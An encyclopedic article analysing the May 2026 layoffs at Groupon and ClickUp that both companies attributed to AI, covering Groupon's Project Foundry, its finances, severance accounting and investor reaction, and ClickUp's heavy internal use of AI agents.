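# The Groupon and ClickUp layoffs of May 2026

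## The two companies before 2026

In May 2026 two American internet companies, ClickUp and Groupon, each announced that they would cut between a fifth and a quarter of their jobs, and both tied the cuts to artificial intelligence (AI). ClickUp is a private company that makes work-management software. On May 21 its founder and chief executive, Zeb Evans, announced that it would cut 22% of its staff. According to The Next Web's *ClickUp cuts 22 per cent of staff*, Evans presented this as a restructuring around AI agents and denied that costs were the reason. Groupon, a listed online marketplace for local deals, disclosed on May 26 that it would cut up to 400 jobs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Groupon to Cut Up to 400 Jobs; COO Jiri Ponrt to Resign* (2026), this was the first phase of a plan Groupon calls Project Foundry, which aims to rebuild the company as "AI-native".

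An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps, under some human direction. An agent handling a complaint about a voucher could write a reply, as a chatbot would, but also look up the order, check it against the refund rules and pay the money back, while an employee oversees many such cases at once. "AI-native" is a label companies give themselves for organizing their work around AI systems from the start, and there is no agreed test for it. Groupon, founded in 2008, can only become AI-native by rebuilding. Its *2Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes management's version, in which AI does all the repetitive work and employees either manage agents or talk to customers and merchants.

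Both cuts are AI-attributed layoffs, meaning job cuts that the employer links to AI, whether or not AI caused them. Groupon made the link in a Form 8-K, the report that a US listed company must file with the securities regulator soon after a major event. Boardroom Alpha, a data service for company filings, lists a chief executive's departure, an acquisition and a bankruptcy as typical examples. ClickUp's Evans made the link in a post on X. Groupon answers to the regulator for the numbers in its filing, while nobody outside ClickUp can hold Evans to account for his post in a comparable way.

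### Groupon

Groupon started in Chicago in October 2008 as an offshoot of The Point, a website for organizing collective action. It originally sent subscribers in each city one email a day, offering a discount at a local restaurant, salon or gym. The company went public in November 2011, and in its annual report for 2012, *Form 10-K* (2013), it reported offering deals in 48 countries. A searchable website and app have since replaced the daily email, but the basic transaction is much the same. A customer buys a voucher from Groupon and redeems it with the merchant, and Groupon keeps part of the money and passes on the rest.

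Groupon shares what customers pay with merchants, so its size can be measured by billings or by revenue. Billings are the total that customers pay through Groupon, before merchants receive their share. For most sales, revenue is only the part that Groupon keeps. For example, if a customer pays $50 for a massage and the salon receives $35, billings go up by $50 and revenue by $15. The actual proportion is similar. Groupon (2026) reported billings of $1.7 billion and revenue of $498.4 million for 2025, or about 30 cents of revenue per dollar of billings. Nearly all revenue now comes from local services and experiences, which brought in $124.5 million of the $132.7 million total in the last quarter of 2025.

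Groupon used to need many people to sell discounts for small businesses. At the end of 2012 it employed 4,677 sales representatives to sign up merchants. City planners set the terms and timing of each deal, and editors researched the merchant and wrote up the offer in a humorous house style. A merchant services team then prepared the business for the rush of customers, and a customer service department answered questions afterwards. Much of this work is routine writing, scheduling and answering of queries, so it is easy to see why language models would appeal to such a company. But Groupon wanted to automate before these models existed, and in its report for 2012 it told shareholders that it was continuing to automate its support functions.

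Groupon's year-end headcount peaked in 2014. In the table, the headcount for that year comes from Groupon's annual report, the billings and revenue from its results announcement, and the customer count from its earnings release. The 2025 headcount comes from *Groupon, Inc. (GRPN)* (2026), a page on the financial data site Stock Analysis, and the other 2025 figures come from Groupon. Active customers are accounts that made a purchase in the previous twelve months.

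| | 2014 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at year-end | 11,843 | 1,734 | −85% |
| Active customers at year-end | 53.9 million | 16.2 million | −70% |
| Billings | $7.6 billion | $1.7 billion | −78% |
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $498 million | −84% |

The American Bazaar (2026) found the same figure of 1,734 employees in Groupon's April 2026 proxy statement. The count includes full-time, part-time, seasonal and temporary employees but excludes independent contractors.

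The revenue row somewhat overstates the decline. In 2014 Groupon sold some merchandise directly and counted the full price as revenue, but it has since left those sales to other merchants. Some of the job losses also came from Groupon selling businesses. The 2014 headcount included Ticket Monster, a South Korean deals site that had about 1,000 employees when Groupon bought it that January. Groupon gave up control of it the following year. The customer count, which is not distorted by such changes, fell by more than two thirds.

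Groupon's headcount fell in each of the eleven years after 2014, though not every year had announced layoffs. In September 2015, the company planned to cut 1,100 jobs, according to *This is why Groupon plans to cut 1,100 jobs worldwide* (Addady, 2015). *Groupon cuts 1,100 jobs worldwide* (Bosteels, 2015) put this at about one in ten of the company's 10,686 employees and listed seven markets that Groupon was leaving, including Morocco and Uruguay.

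Groupon's headcount fell most steeply in 2020. In April, as the pandemic closed the restaurants and salons whose vouchers Groupon sold, the board approved a restructuring in several phases. Stocknear's data page *Groupon Inc. (GRPN)* (2025) lists 6,345 employees at the end of 2019 and 4,159 a year later. The net fall of 2,186, or about a third, includes resignations and is offset by new hires, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the layoffs.

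Another plan followed in August 2022. Morris (2022) reported in *Groupon cuts 500 jobs as sales slump* that Groupon had laid off over 500 of its 3,416 employees, or 15%, in sales, engineering, merchant development and marketing. Most of them worked at the Chicago headquarters. Groupon cited slowing sales and a second-quarter loss of $91 million. Its chief executive, Kedar Deshpande, expected the layoffs, together with new spending on marketing, to return the company to positive cash flow by the end of the year. Groupon also planned to close its merchandise business in Australia and give up office space.

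In its annual report for 2022, Groupon (2023) warned of "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue as a going concern, meaning that it might be unable to meet its obligations over the coming year. Dušan Šenkypl replaced Deshpande as chief executive in 2023. Groupon continued its 2022 plan in further phases, and by the end of 2023 it had 2,213 employees, 691 fewer than a year earlier.

The new management also repaired the company's finances. In November 2023 Groupon began to offer its stockholders $80 million in new shares, and the investment firm Pale Fire Capital committed to buying any shares they didn't buy. Groupon ended its bank credit agreement in February 2024, and in July its board decided to withdraw from the local deals business in Italy. By then Groupon had far fewer employees than when it went public, and they were more widely spread. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2024,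 it had websites in thirteen countries and 2,079 employees, of whom 676 worked in sales. Only 456 employees were in North America.

Groupon's billings rose 7% in 2025 and its revenue rose 1%. Šenkypl described 2025 as the first year in a decade in which both had grown. Excluding exchange-rate effects, revenue grew 0.3%, so it had stopped shrinking but was almost flat.

Groupon lost $81.1 million from continuing operations that year under standard accounting rules, but reported positive adjusted EBITDA, its preferred measure, of $69.3 million. Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (the last two spread the cost of long-lived assets over several years), with further items that the company chooses to leave out. Groupon leaves out the pay that employees receive in shares and a group of "special charges", which include the one-time costs of restructuring.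 In a layoff, these are mostly severance pay. A layoff therefore raises Groupon's adjusted EBITDA as soon as the wages stop, without the severance ever reducing it.

Groupon still cut its workforce during that better year, ending 2025 with 345 fewer employees than it had at the start, a drop of 17%. Yet it recorded a restructuring credit of $34,000 for the year. This suggests that the company left vacancies unfilled rather than carrying out a large formal layoff, although a layoff whose severance had been booked in earlier years could produce the same result. Either way, the reduction in the twelve months before Project Foundry began was nearly as large as the one announced in May 2026.

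Groupon's market value fell from about $971 million in early September 2025 (Stocknear) to $469 million on April 2, 2026 (Stock Analysis), about eight weeks before the layoff announcement. At the end of 2025, the company held $296.1 million in cash and owed about $343 million on convertible notes, which are debt that lenders can exchange for shares.

### ClickUp

ClickUp, whose legal name is Mango Technologies, is based in San Diego. It sells subscriptions to a cloud application that teams use to plan projects, assign tasks and track progress. According to a profile by Contrary Research, Evans's earlier company, Fast Followerz, sold social-media automation tools to artists and influencers and had 25 employees and $2.5 million in annual revenue by 2015.

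Most public information about ClickUp's finances concerns its fundraising. According to SiliconANGLE's *Productivity software startup ClickUp lets go 10% of its workforce* (2023), investors had put in more than $537 million by July 2023, including $400 million in a single round in late 2021. That round valued the company at $4 billion. News reports still cited this figure in May 2026, but it reflects what one group of investors would pay four and a half years earlier, and there has been no public share price to compare it with since.

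Groupon publishes its loss, cash and severance costs every quarter. ClickUp is private and publishes no accounts, so its revenue and profit figures become public only when the company or someone close to it releases them, and outsiders cannot check them against published statements. Profit is the figure a reader would most want when a chief executive says that a layoff has nothing to do with costs.

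The size of ClickUp's staff is uncertain. The website Jobbi estimated it at 1,500 before the May 2026 cut but did not explain the estimate's source. ClickUp had about 900 employees in mid-2023. If both numbers are roughly right, its workforce grew by about two-thirds in the three years after its previous layoff, and the 22% cut reversed only part of that growth.

ClickUp had cut staff twice before. It laid off 7% of its employees in May 2022 and made a second round of cuts on July 4, 2023. *ClickUp cuts 10% of its workforce* (Singh, 2023), TechCrunch's original report on the second round, gave 10% of a staff of about 900, or about 90 people. SiliconANGLE, which had confirmation from the company, also reported about 90 and added that the employees would leave over several months. CRN's *Tech Layoffs* (2023) gave a slightly wider range of 90 to 100 people out of 900 to 1,000.

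In the statement that CRN printed, Evans said ClickUp was cutting jobs in 2023 "primarily to move a portion of our support roles to lower-cost regions", and that the change would make the company efficient enough to be ready for a stock-market listing. Singh also reported that ClickUp wanted to be more efficient and better placed to go public during a market slowdown. ClickUp was still private when Evans announced the 22% cut nearly three years later.

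## Groupon's AI program, January to May 2026

Groupon announced its AI strategy on March 10, 2026, together with its results for the fourth quarter of 2025. Billings grew 4% and revenue 2%, but both fell short of the company's forecast, as did adjusted EBITDA. Asianet Newsable reported that the shares dropped 11% in after-hours trading. In a separate press release that day, Groupon (2026) announced a board committee for AI and named Amit Shah, a technology executive, as its first chair.

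Shah founded and runs InstaLILY AI, which builds agents that automate work inside large companies, and was previously president of the flower and gift seller 1-800-Flowers.com. Groupon gave the committee four subjects to oversee: how AI spending fits the company's long-term use of capital, responsible practices such as transparency, technical risks such as cybersecurity and dependence on a few vendors, and the AI skills of the workforce. In the release, Groupon promised "independent oversight". The next morning, in Groupon's *GRPN Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Šenkypl said Shah would also join management's discussions, judge how well the managers understood AI, and help build new AI products and sources of revenue. That gave Groupon expertise it probably needed, but it also meant that Shah, as chair, would oversee work he had helped shape.

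Much of the March announcement was about customers' AI agents. Groupon expected people to start asking agents to find and buy services such as massages, and Šenkypl wanted the marketplace to be technically ready for these purchases by the middle of 2026. On the call, he also set out plans for Groupon's own staff. He wanted AI to write all of the company's code by the end of the year, and every employee to manage AI agents. He expected the separate product and engineering teams to be replaced by "builders", who would take a feature from design to delivery.

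Someone on the call asked in writing what productivity gains Groupon was already seeing in engineering. Šenkypl gave no measurement, but said that the new way of working could let Groupon deliver ten or more times as many product improvements, and that he already saw this with individual employees. Even if he was right about them, they were the company's most enthusiastic users of AI, so their results are a poor guide to what everyone else would achieve.

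### Project Foundry

Groupon launched Project Foundry in the first quarter to carry out the internal part of this plan. According to Groupon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the regulator on May 7, the project aimed to put AI agents into every function and change how employees work, rather than to launch a particular product.

Groupon's *GRPN 2026 Q1 Earnings Commentary* (2026), a letter to shareholders of the same date, gives the fullest account of the program. From March the company's leaders met weekly, and at times daily, to work on Foundry. They mapped the main workflows in their departments, deployed a first set of agents and assessed whether their teams were ready to use more of them. Management expected every leader to be using agents daily at work by the end of June. This target was easy to meet, since a manager could use an agent every day without the department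 getting more done.

Under Foundry, Groupon also expected its leaders to do hands-on work alongside their teams, and it began to reorganize employees into small groups it called "speedboats". Each speedboat would include people from several functions and take full responsibility for one result for customers or merchants. Groupon wanted to cut out the time employees spent waiting for one another. Previously, a marketing manager might have needed an analyst to pull data and an engineer to build a campaign. Now the manager would get direct access to the data and use AI tools to do both. Groupon wrote that it was removing the "traditional analytical and engineering layers" between an idea and its execution, and it is hard to see how it could do so without cutting some of the jobs in those layers.

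### The AI systems and how far they had got

By early May, some of Groupon's AI systems were in production, meaning employees or customers used them for real work, while others were still pilots or targets. The table is based on Groupon's letter.

| System | Job | Stage in early May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice agents | Phone small businesses and arrange sales meetings | Pilot |
| Groupon IQ | Create and manage deals | In production in the content and sales teams |
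| Review summaries | Condense customers' reviews of a merchant | Live across the marketplace |
| Marketing tools | Evaluate campaigns, write variants of ads, run tests | In use by the marketing teams |
| AI-built demos | Replace written specifications at the start of product work | In use, with some simple features released without engineers |
| Agents for leaders | Help with daily work | First agents deployed, with use by every leader due by the end of June |

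The voice agents probably mattered most for jobs, because salespeople make up so much of Groupon's workforce. An agent contacts a small business to arrange a meeting, and a salesperson then tries to close the deal. Groupon wanted agents to set up most of its meetings with new merchants by the end of 2026. It gave shareholders no figures from the pilot, such as how many calls led to a meeting or how many of those merchants signed up. The number of sign-ups would be more useful, since an agent could book many meetings with businesses that were unlikely to join.

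Groupon IQ was further along. In an interview on Groupon's careers site, Masha Sharma, who leads the team responsible for merchants' experience of the platform, explained how the company's AI deal creation works, though the interview does not use the name Groupon IQ. The system has a playbook for each type of service that records which prices and titles sell, what fine print the law requires, what licenses the merchant needs and how often customers ask for refunds. When the owner of a waxing studio in Chicago signs up, for example, the system uses the relevant playbook to choose services and a discount, write the description and list the compliance documents. Sharma said it produces a complete deal in under 60 seconds.

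Each deal then goes through automated checks. Some apply fixed rules, while language models score the deal on 24 dimensions, and the system holds back deals that don't pass. The merchant reviews and approves the final version, but this may be a weaker check than it sounds. Sharma's reason for building the tool was that small business owners have no time to work out pricing, fine print and compliance, and an owner without that time is not well placed to spot mistakes in them.

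The 60-second figure also covers only the drafting. Sharma said the median time to launch a campaign was still measured in days, against a goal of minutes. She also said that seeing an AI-generated deal outperform a manually created one would settle the argument inside the company, which suggests that Groupon did not yet have that evidence when she gave the interview.

The review summaries were instead meant to help Groupon rank higher in search results. Šenkypl said in March that Google was changing its rules in response to the large number of AI-generated pages, and was favoring original material written by users. Groupon has years of customer reviews, which it had not displayed prominently on its site. It now uses AI to turn them into summaries and answers to common questions. Groupon had mostly not paid people to do this work before, so using AI for it could bring in customers without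 replacing many employees.

In marketing, Groupon used its own agents as well as tools bought from others. Buryan, Groupon's marketing chief, described an agent that checked the company's performance reports in *How Groupon is engineering its AI-first future*, an article for Google's advertising site. The totals looked correct, but the agent found that they did not match the more detailed figures, which led the team to a problem that was costing Groupon revenue. Buryan also praised AI Max, a Google product that matches ads to unusual searches. For example, someone looking for a particular stylist in a small Phoenix suburb would see a relevant local ad instead of a national one for hair salons. Groupon tested AI Max against its existing method in a few categories, but Buryan gave no results, and a customer story on a vendor's own site is likely to be favorable.

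The AI program's closest thing to a measured result was in search traffic. Groupon told shareholders that its traffic from unpaid search results had been weak early in the year and began to improve in mid-April. It attributed the improvement to pages about local areas that a small team had produced with AI agents, but did not publish its size. Groupon had also been moving its international sites to a new web platform, which it said had improved search traffic there, so the AI-produced pages may explain only part of the improvement.

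Email also returned to growth by April, mainly because of a new customer database. According to Šenkypl, engineers using the old system needed weeks to set up a campaign such as a follow-up offer to people who had bought a spa voucher. Marketing staff can now build one themselves by dragging and dropping. Foundry was meant to remove delays like this, but the improvement came from fairly conventional software, in a project that began before Foundry did.

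The systems furthest along in May were mostly those that helped employees write and analyze, while the one most likely to take over a whole task from salespeople was still a pilot. Groupon told the regulator that Foundry's financial impact was "not yet reasonably estimable". In March, Groupon's *Form 8-K* (2026) included only a general warning about its use of AI among its risks. By May the company had added the risk that its public statements about AI agents might prove "not adequately substantiated". The addition shows that Groupon's lawyers thought investors might later challenge these statements, but it was not an admission that they were false, since companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

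### The first quarter and the job cuts

Groupon's results for January to March, published on May 7, were weak. According to Groupon's *Global Revenue flat and Billings down 1%* (2026), billings fell 1% from a year earlier to $383 million, or 3% at constant exchange rates. Revenue was flat at $117 million, the bottom of the $117 million to $120 million range that the company had forecast in March, according to Zacks' *Groupon Q4 Earnings Meet Estimates, Revenues Rise 2% Year Over Year*. Adjusted EBITDA fell from $15.3 million to $12.8 million, just below the forecast of $13 million to $15 million.

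Under standard accounting rules, Groupon went from a profit of $8.0 million on continuing operations to a loss of $12.6 million. About three quarters of the change came from taxes and items such as interest and currency movements. The operating result, which excludes these, went from a profit of $1.9 million to a loss of $3.3 million.

Management named several causes. Fewer sales came through unpaid search and Groupon's emails and notifications to customers. Sales from large national brands fell after four quarters of growth. The number of small businesses on the North American marketplace was roughly flat after growing quickly, and the health and beauty category had its first soft quarter in over a year. Severe winter weather also hurt sales in January and February. The number of active customers still rose 5%, but they bought 5% fewer vouchers and other items than a year earlier.

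Foundry could plausibly help with some of these problems. Voice agents might bring in more small businesses, and AI-written local pages might bring back search traffic. It couldn't help with the weather, and probably not much with the national brands. Šenkypl had said in March that deals with those brands take months to negotiate, that a partner hired to find new ones had disappointed, and that many brands no longer wanted to show their discounts publicly.

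Groupon said that its first-quarter results did not yet reflect the operating impact of Foundry. That may be true of the benefits, but the results already included some of the costs. Groupon cut about 5% of its workforce during the quarter "as we rebuild our operating model toward AI-native execution" and recorded roughly $2 million in severance. It counted the severance as an ordinary operating expense instead of a restructuring charge, so it reduced adjusted EBITDA. Without the severance, adjusted EBITDA would have been about $14.8 million, near the top of the forecast range.

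The company also told shareholders that it expected to cut about 15% more in the second quarter. The board had not yet approved this, and in some countries Groupon first had to consult employee representatives. Based on the year-end headcount of 1,734, the first cut was about 90 people and the second would be about 250, a combined reduction of about 19%. The plan the board approved two weeks later allowed Groupon to cut up to 400 positions, but PYMNTS's *Groupon Cuts 400 Jobs to Fund AI Pivot* noted that this number includes contractors.

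### Speed or cost?

Šenkypl's argument for Foundry was about speed. He argued that AI is shortening the time between noticing a customer's problem and releasing a solution, and that slower companies will fall behind. Asked about productivity in March, he said that AI would "obviously" bring higher efficiency, but he put more weight on how much more Groupon could build. The May letter also gave speed as the purpose of the job cuts.

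Large teams spend a lot of time on handovers and approvals, so a small team that can do its own analysis and build its own software may finish sooner. Groupon could also afford to delay the job cuts. Between March 10 and May 7 it spent about $30 million buying back shares, more than the $20 million to $25 million a year that it later expected to save from the layoffs.

But a company that only wanted speed could have kept its staff and used AI to produce more. The argument about small teams explains why Groupon might regroup its employees and need fewer managers or analysts, but not why it chose to cut 15%. Groupon also mentioned cost repeatedly in its own documents. In the letter, it paired the 15% cut with "other significant cost-reduction and automation actions", and in the Form 10-Q, it gave one of its aims as bringing its cost structure into line with its new way of working.

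The weak quarter gave management a reason to care about costs. Groupon kept its full-year forecast of $70 million to $75 million in adjusted EBITDA, though it had made only $12.8 million in the first quarter and expected $13 million to $15 million in the second. To reach the bottom of the range, it would need at least $42 million in the second half, compared with $38 million in the second half of 2025. Management expected growth to pick up, and that might make up the difference, but lowering payroll was more dependable. When Groupon announced the layoffs later in May, it raised the forecast to between $75 million and $80 million, Bloomberg Law reported.

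Groupon's headcount fell 17% during 2025, but its selling and administrative costs, excluding share-based pay and depreciation, were flat in the first quarter of 2026. Without severance, they would have fallen by only about 3%. Higher-paid hires may partly explain the small savings, since Groupon said it was raising its hiring standards and looking for "AI-first builders".

After the layoffs became public, Groupon made the cost argument more openly. It said in a statement reported by the Miami Herald that the margins in local commerce do not support a "human-bandwidth solution" to growth. In other words, each small merchant brings in too little money to pay for the staff time needed to sign it up and serve it. Speed and cost are hard to separate on this view, because an agent that lets one salesperson handle more merchants also lets Groupon employ fewer salespeople for the same number.

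## Groupon's filing of May 26: jobs, costs and savings

Groupon's board approved the first phase of the restructuring on May 21, two weeks after the company told shareholders to expect more job cuts. US companies have four business days to report such a decision, and Groupon filed its Form 8-K on May 26, after a holiday weekend. It planned to cut up to 400 positions worldwide, counting employees and contractors, and expected to complete most of the cuts by the end of September.

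The cuts could take longer in countries where the law requires consultations, according to the Miami Herald's *Discount giant Groupon cuts 100s of jobs after customer shift* (2026). Groupon had told shareholders on May 7 that their outcome was "not predetermined". Its four largest markets outside North America are the UK, Germany, France and Spain, which all require employers to consult before large layoffs. The figure of 400 was therefore a maximum, and the final number depended partly on talks with employee representatives.

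In the filing, Groupon called cutting the 400 positions the "initial phase" and said it was evaluating further cost reductions and automation under Project Foundry. These would need the board's approval, and Groupon expected to complete any it went ahead with by the end of 2027.

### What "nearly 25%" means

News outlets described the cut as nearly a quarter of Groupon's workforce. Miami Herald's *Groupon laying off 400 employees* compared the 400 positions with the 1,734 people Groupon employed at the end of 2025, which gives 23%. But the 400 includes independent contractors, who are not counted in the 1,734. The American Bazaar (2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew how many of the 400 were contractors, so 23% overstates the share of employees cut if any of them were.

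The year-end headcount was also out of date by May, because Groupon had cut about 5% of its staff in the first quarter. If nothing else changed, that left roughly 1,650 employees. The 400 positions would be 24% of that total, but the problem with contractors remains.

The 15% cut that Groupon had expected on May 7 came to about 250 people. The board approved a plan that allowed for about 150 more, or about 400 in total. Perhaps the board wanted a deeper cut than management had outlined, or perhaps the 15% covered only employees and the other 150 were contractors. The second explanation fits the numbers well, since 250 employees would be 15% of the reduced workforce, but Groupon gave no breakdown that would confirm it. If it is right, Groupon planned to lay off about one in seven of its employees, far fewer than the headlines suggested.

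### Costs and savings

The table shows Groupon's estimates, as reported in Sharecast News' *Groupon to lay off 400 staff worldwide, shares rise* (2026) and the Miami Herald. It also shows the amounts per position if Groupon cuts all 400. The restructuring charge is mostly severance pay. Annualized savings are what Groupon would save in a full year after completing the cuts.

| | Groupon's estimate | Per position |
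|---|---|---|
| Restructuring charge | $7 million to $13 million | $17,500 to $32,500 |
| Annualized savings | $20 million to $25 million | $50,000 to $62,500 |
| Gross savings in 2026 | $10 million to $12 million | $25,000 to $30,000 |
| Net savings in 2026, after reinvestment | about $5 million | about $12,500 |

A saving of $50,000 to $62,500 per position is low for an American software engineer, even before benefits, which suggests that many of the positions were in countries with lower wages or were fairly junior. The charge per position is similar to that of the first quarter, when Groupon paid about $2 million in severance to about 90 people, or roughly $23,000 each.

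If Groupon keeps all of the savings, it would recover the charge within about eight months of the employees leaving. At best, it would spend $7 million to save $25 million a year and recover the charge in a little over three months. At worst, it would spend $13 million to save $20 million a year and need about eight months. If it reinvested half of the savings every year, it would need about seven to sixteen months.

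Groupon's selling and administrative costs, excluding share-based pay and depreciation, were about $59 million in the first quarter, or $236 million a year at that rate. The layoffs would save roughly a tenth of that, though the number of positions affected equals up to a quarter of Groupon's workforce. The difference is partly due to low pay per position and partly to costs such as rent, technology and professional fees, which do not fall when people leave.

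Groupon estimated that it would save $10 million to $12 million in 2026. That is about half a year's savings, so the average position would have to come off the payroll around the start of July. If everyone stayed until the end of September, Groupon would save only $5 million to $6 million by the end of the year. It must have expected many of the employees and contractors to leave within weeks of the announcement.

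Groupon planned to reinvest up to half of the 2026 savings in "marketing, AI infrastructure, and talent density". "Talent density" means the proportion of employees who are very capable, so some of the money would probably pay for new hires, and Groupon's headcount might fall by less than the number of people it laid off. Groupon did not say how much would go to AI. Spending the whole $5 million to $6 million on marketing would equal only about a sixth of its first-quarter marketing expense.

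After reinvestment, Groupon expected to keep about $5 million of the savings from the layoffs in 2026. It raised its forecast for adjusted EBITDA by the same amount, to between $75 million and $80 million. Because the layoffs account for the whole increase, the new forecast is not evidence that Groupon expected higher sales.

The restructuring charge would exceed the $5 million gain, so under standard accounting rules the plan would reduce Groupon's pre-tax result for 2026 by about $2 million to $8 million. Groupon excludes restructuring charges such as this one from adjusted EBITDA, but it had included the first-quarter severance. When an analyst asked about the severance on May 8, in Groupon's *GRPN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Rana Kashyap replied that the earlier cuts were part of ongoing activities, not part of a board-approved restructuring. Kashyap said this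 policy was consistent with regulators' guidance.

Groupon had explained its rule before it announced the larger layoff, and it had followed the rule when that made its results look worse. But if Groupon had treated the new severance like the first-quarter severance, it would have had to lower its forecast instead of raising it.

Leaving out severance makes sense for an investor who wants to know what Groupon will earn once the layoffs are over, but less so if the layoffs keep coming. Groupon restructures so often that severance is close to a regular cost of doing business. It already excluded the costs of its 2020, 2022 and Italian restructuring plans, and it was considering further cuts until the end of 2027.

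The estimate for 2027 is harder to interpret. The Miami Herald reported that Groupon projected net savings of $5 million in 2026 and $7.5 million in 2027. If $7.5 million is the total for 2027, Groupon expected to keep 30% to 38% of the annualized savings. If it is in addition to the $5 million from 2026, the total is $12.5 million, half of the $25 million at the top of the range. The second reading fits better with a plan to reinvest half of the savings.

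### How investors reacted

Groupon's shares rose on May 26, but by less than when the company first mentioned the cuts. London trading prices in Twelve Data's *Historical data* (2026) show a 16% rise on May 8, the day after Groupon published its first-quarter results and the plan to cut 15%. Groupon also reported on May 7 that sales were improving in April and that it had been buying back shares, so the layoffs may explain only part of the rise.

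Groupon's shares closed at $18.93 on Nasdaq on May 22, according to Twelve Data. By late morning in New York on May 26, they were up 3.4% at $19.57, a level they had not closed above since November, Sharecast News reported. IBTimes UK's *Groupon Cuts 25% Workforce Globally* put the day's rise at more than 5%. Stocktwits' *GRPN Stock Rises Premarket* reported a further gain before the market opened on May 27.

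Groupon had about 38 million shares outstanding, so a 64-cent rise in its share price added about $24 million to its market value, equal to only about one year of gross savings from the layoffs. Investors may have already expected most of the cut, or doubted that the savings would last.

The shares had lost that gain by June 2, when they closed at $18.80, according to Stock Unlock (2026), slightly below their price before the filing. Many things move a share price over a week, so the fall is weak evidence that investors had changed their minds about the layoffs, and the early rise is equally weak evidence that the plan was good.

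### Which jobs, and why

Groupon's spokesperson, Mike Tepeli, told the Chicago Tribune, in an interview the Miami Herald also published, that the cuts would affect sales, software engineering, customer service and human resources. Offices around the world, including the Chicago headquarters, would lose staff, but Tepeli declined to say how many jobs each would lose.

Groupon's Chicago workforce had shrunk to 150 by January 2024, when the company moved to a smaller office. By the end of 2025 it had recovered to 377, and Groupon had added a second floor. The company as a whole lost several hundred employees over roughly the same period, so a growing share of its staff was in Chicago shortly before it announced cuts there.

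Tepeli said AI would handle sales tasks, from finding potential merchants to sending follow-up emails. Groupon was "not fully replacing" its sales team. On the May 8 call, Šenkypl had argued that AI callers could phone many small businesses at once, at times that suited their owners. An analyst who usually hangs up on AI callers asked whether merchants were booking meetings. Šenkypl said only a small minority refused to talk to AI, but gave no figures. IBTimes UK noted that Groupon had not disclosed how many roles AI would replace directly.

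Tepeli also said that the AI program would make Groupon's operations ten times as efficient. The layoffs imply a much smaller gain, because if the company did the same work with 23% fewer people, each remaining person would do about 30% more. Groupon could instead use AI to do far more work, as Šenkypl hoped, but on May 7 it had forecast revenue growth of only 3% to 5% for the year.

Tepeli said the restructuring was about "how work gets done, not head count targets", yet Groupon had given shareholders a target of about 15% before its board approved a plan. Tepeli also argued that Groupon had adapted slowly to earlier changes, such as mobile and cloud computing, and had lost time, talent and market position each time. That is a reasonable argument for adopting AI early, but it does not explain why 400 was the right number of positions to cut.

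Šenkypl had told analysts on May 8 that saving money was not the main motive, and that this was probably the first time Groupon had discussed such reductions while it was growing. The claim of growth was generous, because Groupon's billings had grown in 2025 but fell 1% in the first quarter of 2026, and its revenue was flat.

Groupon also announced in the filing that its chief operating officer, Jiri Ponrt, had given notice on May 21, the day the board approved the layoffs, and planned to leave on July 10. Ponrt and Šenkypl are partners in Pale Fire Capital, Groupon's largest investor. Groupon described the resignation as voluntary and unrelated to any disagreement, but companies often say this, so it is weak evidence of Ponrt's reasons. On June 8, Groupon (2026) named Aditya Rajkumar, who had worked at DoorDash and 7-Eleven, as the next chief operating officer, starting on August 3. Groupon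 would have no permanent chief operating officer for more than three weeks in the middle of the layoffs.

### The warning about AI statements

Groupon's quarterly report of May 7, filed two weeks before the board approved the 400 cuts, contains the fullest version of its warning that its AI statements might prove "not adequately substantiated". The warning covers statements about how quickly Groupon is deploying AI agents and what it expects them to achieve. Groupon said regulators or investors could take action against it if these statements lacked support or later seemed inconsistent with its results. It added that even a reasonable statement might go out of date because the technology changes so quickly.

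The warning concerns what critics call AI washing, which means presenting a decision or product as driven by AI when it mostly is not. The warning does not show that Groupon was doing this, because Groupon has good reason to include one whether its AI agents work well or badly. US securities law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong, if they include meaningful warnings with those forecasts.

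The protection can cover a forecast, such as Groupon's aim for AI voice agents to arrange most meetings with new merchants by the end of 2026, but not a false statement about the present, such as a claim that a system is already in use when it isn't. To judge those claims, investors would need evidence about the systems, such as the results of the voice-agent pilot, which Groupon had not published.

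In the same report, Groupon warned more specifically that the job cuts might reduce its institutional knowledge, make its remaining employees less engaged and disrupt its operations during the transition. It also said that its attempts at automation might fail "in whole or part". These risks matter more because Groupon expected most of the 400 positions to be gone by the end of September, but its target for the voice agents was the end of December. If the agents were late, the remaining salespeople would have to find new merchants with fewer colleagues to help them.

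## ClickUp's AI agents and the layoffs of May 21

Groupon planned to make most of its job cuts before its AI callers were due to take over most of the work, whereas ClickUp put its agents to work first. *Outnumbered* (Lazzaro, 2026), a Fortune article of May 18, reported that ClickUp had about 3,000 internal agents, roughly three for each employee, and that nearly every task in the company involved them. ClickUp had gone "all in" on agents in January. This was unusual. In a KPMG report for the first quarter of 2026, only 9% of businesses said they were coordinating several agents across their workflows. Evans announced the layoffs three days after the article appeared.

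Evans wanted employees to get used to asking an agent first. Anyone with a question for him had to work through it as far as possible with an AI agent trained to stand in for him before contacting him. He admitted that staff found this jarring. The rule probably works well for routine questions, but it is riskier when the answer depends on something new, because the employee has to guess whether Evans would agree with the agent.

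Evans had also stopped reading email, company chats and project dashboards. An agent reads them for him, decides what he needs to know and sends him a summary laid out like a newspaper. If the summary leaves out something important, Evans may not notice, and an employee who does notice has to take it to the stand-in agent first.

### Three tasks, step by step

Arianna Young, who works in marketing at ClickUp, built an agent to organize webinars, which had been bringing in many potential customers. ClickUp's software builds agents from an employee's plain-language description of a process. For each webinar, Young's agent sets up and assigns the tasks, coordinates the speakers and the schedule, sends the messages that move the work from one person to the next, and prompts Young for any information it needs.

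Setting up a webinar used to take four to five hours and now takes about one, according to ClickUp's *From Mandate to Machine* (2026), a blog post by Kyle Coleman, who leads its marketing. Young went from running one webinar a month to running six a month. She still has to instruct the agent and correct its mistakes. When she once told it that confirming a moderator was important, it treated this as an emergency and alerted her colleagues, so she made it apologize to everyone. A human assistant would probably have known how seriously to take her. Young told Lazzaro that she had to learn not to exaggerate when speaking to agents.

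An employee supplies a single brief for an advertising campaign, and a chain of six agents turns it into event copy, emails, social media posts and ads. ClickUp said this takes one or two hours, down from four to eight. Employees presumably spend some of that time checking the results, since Evans described reviewing agents' work as their main job.

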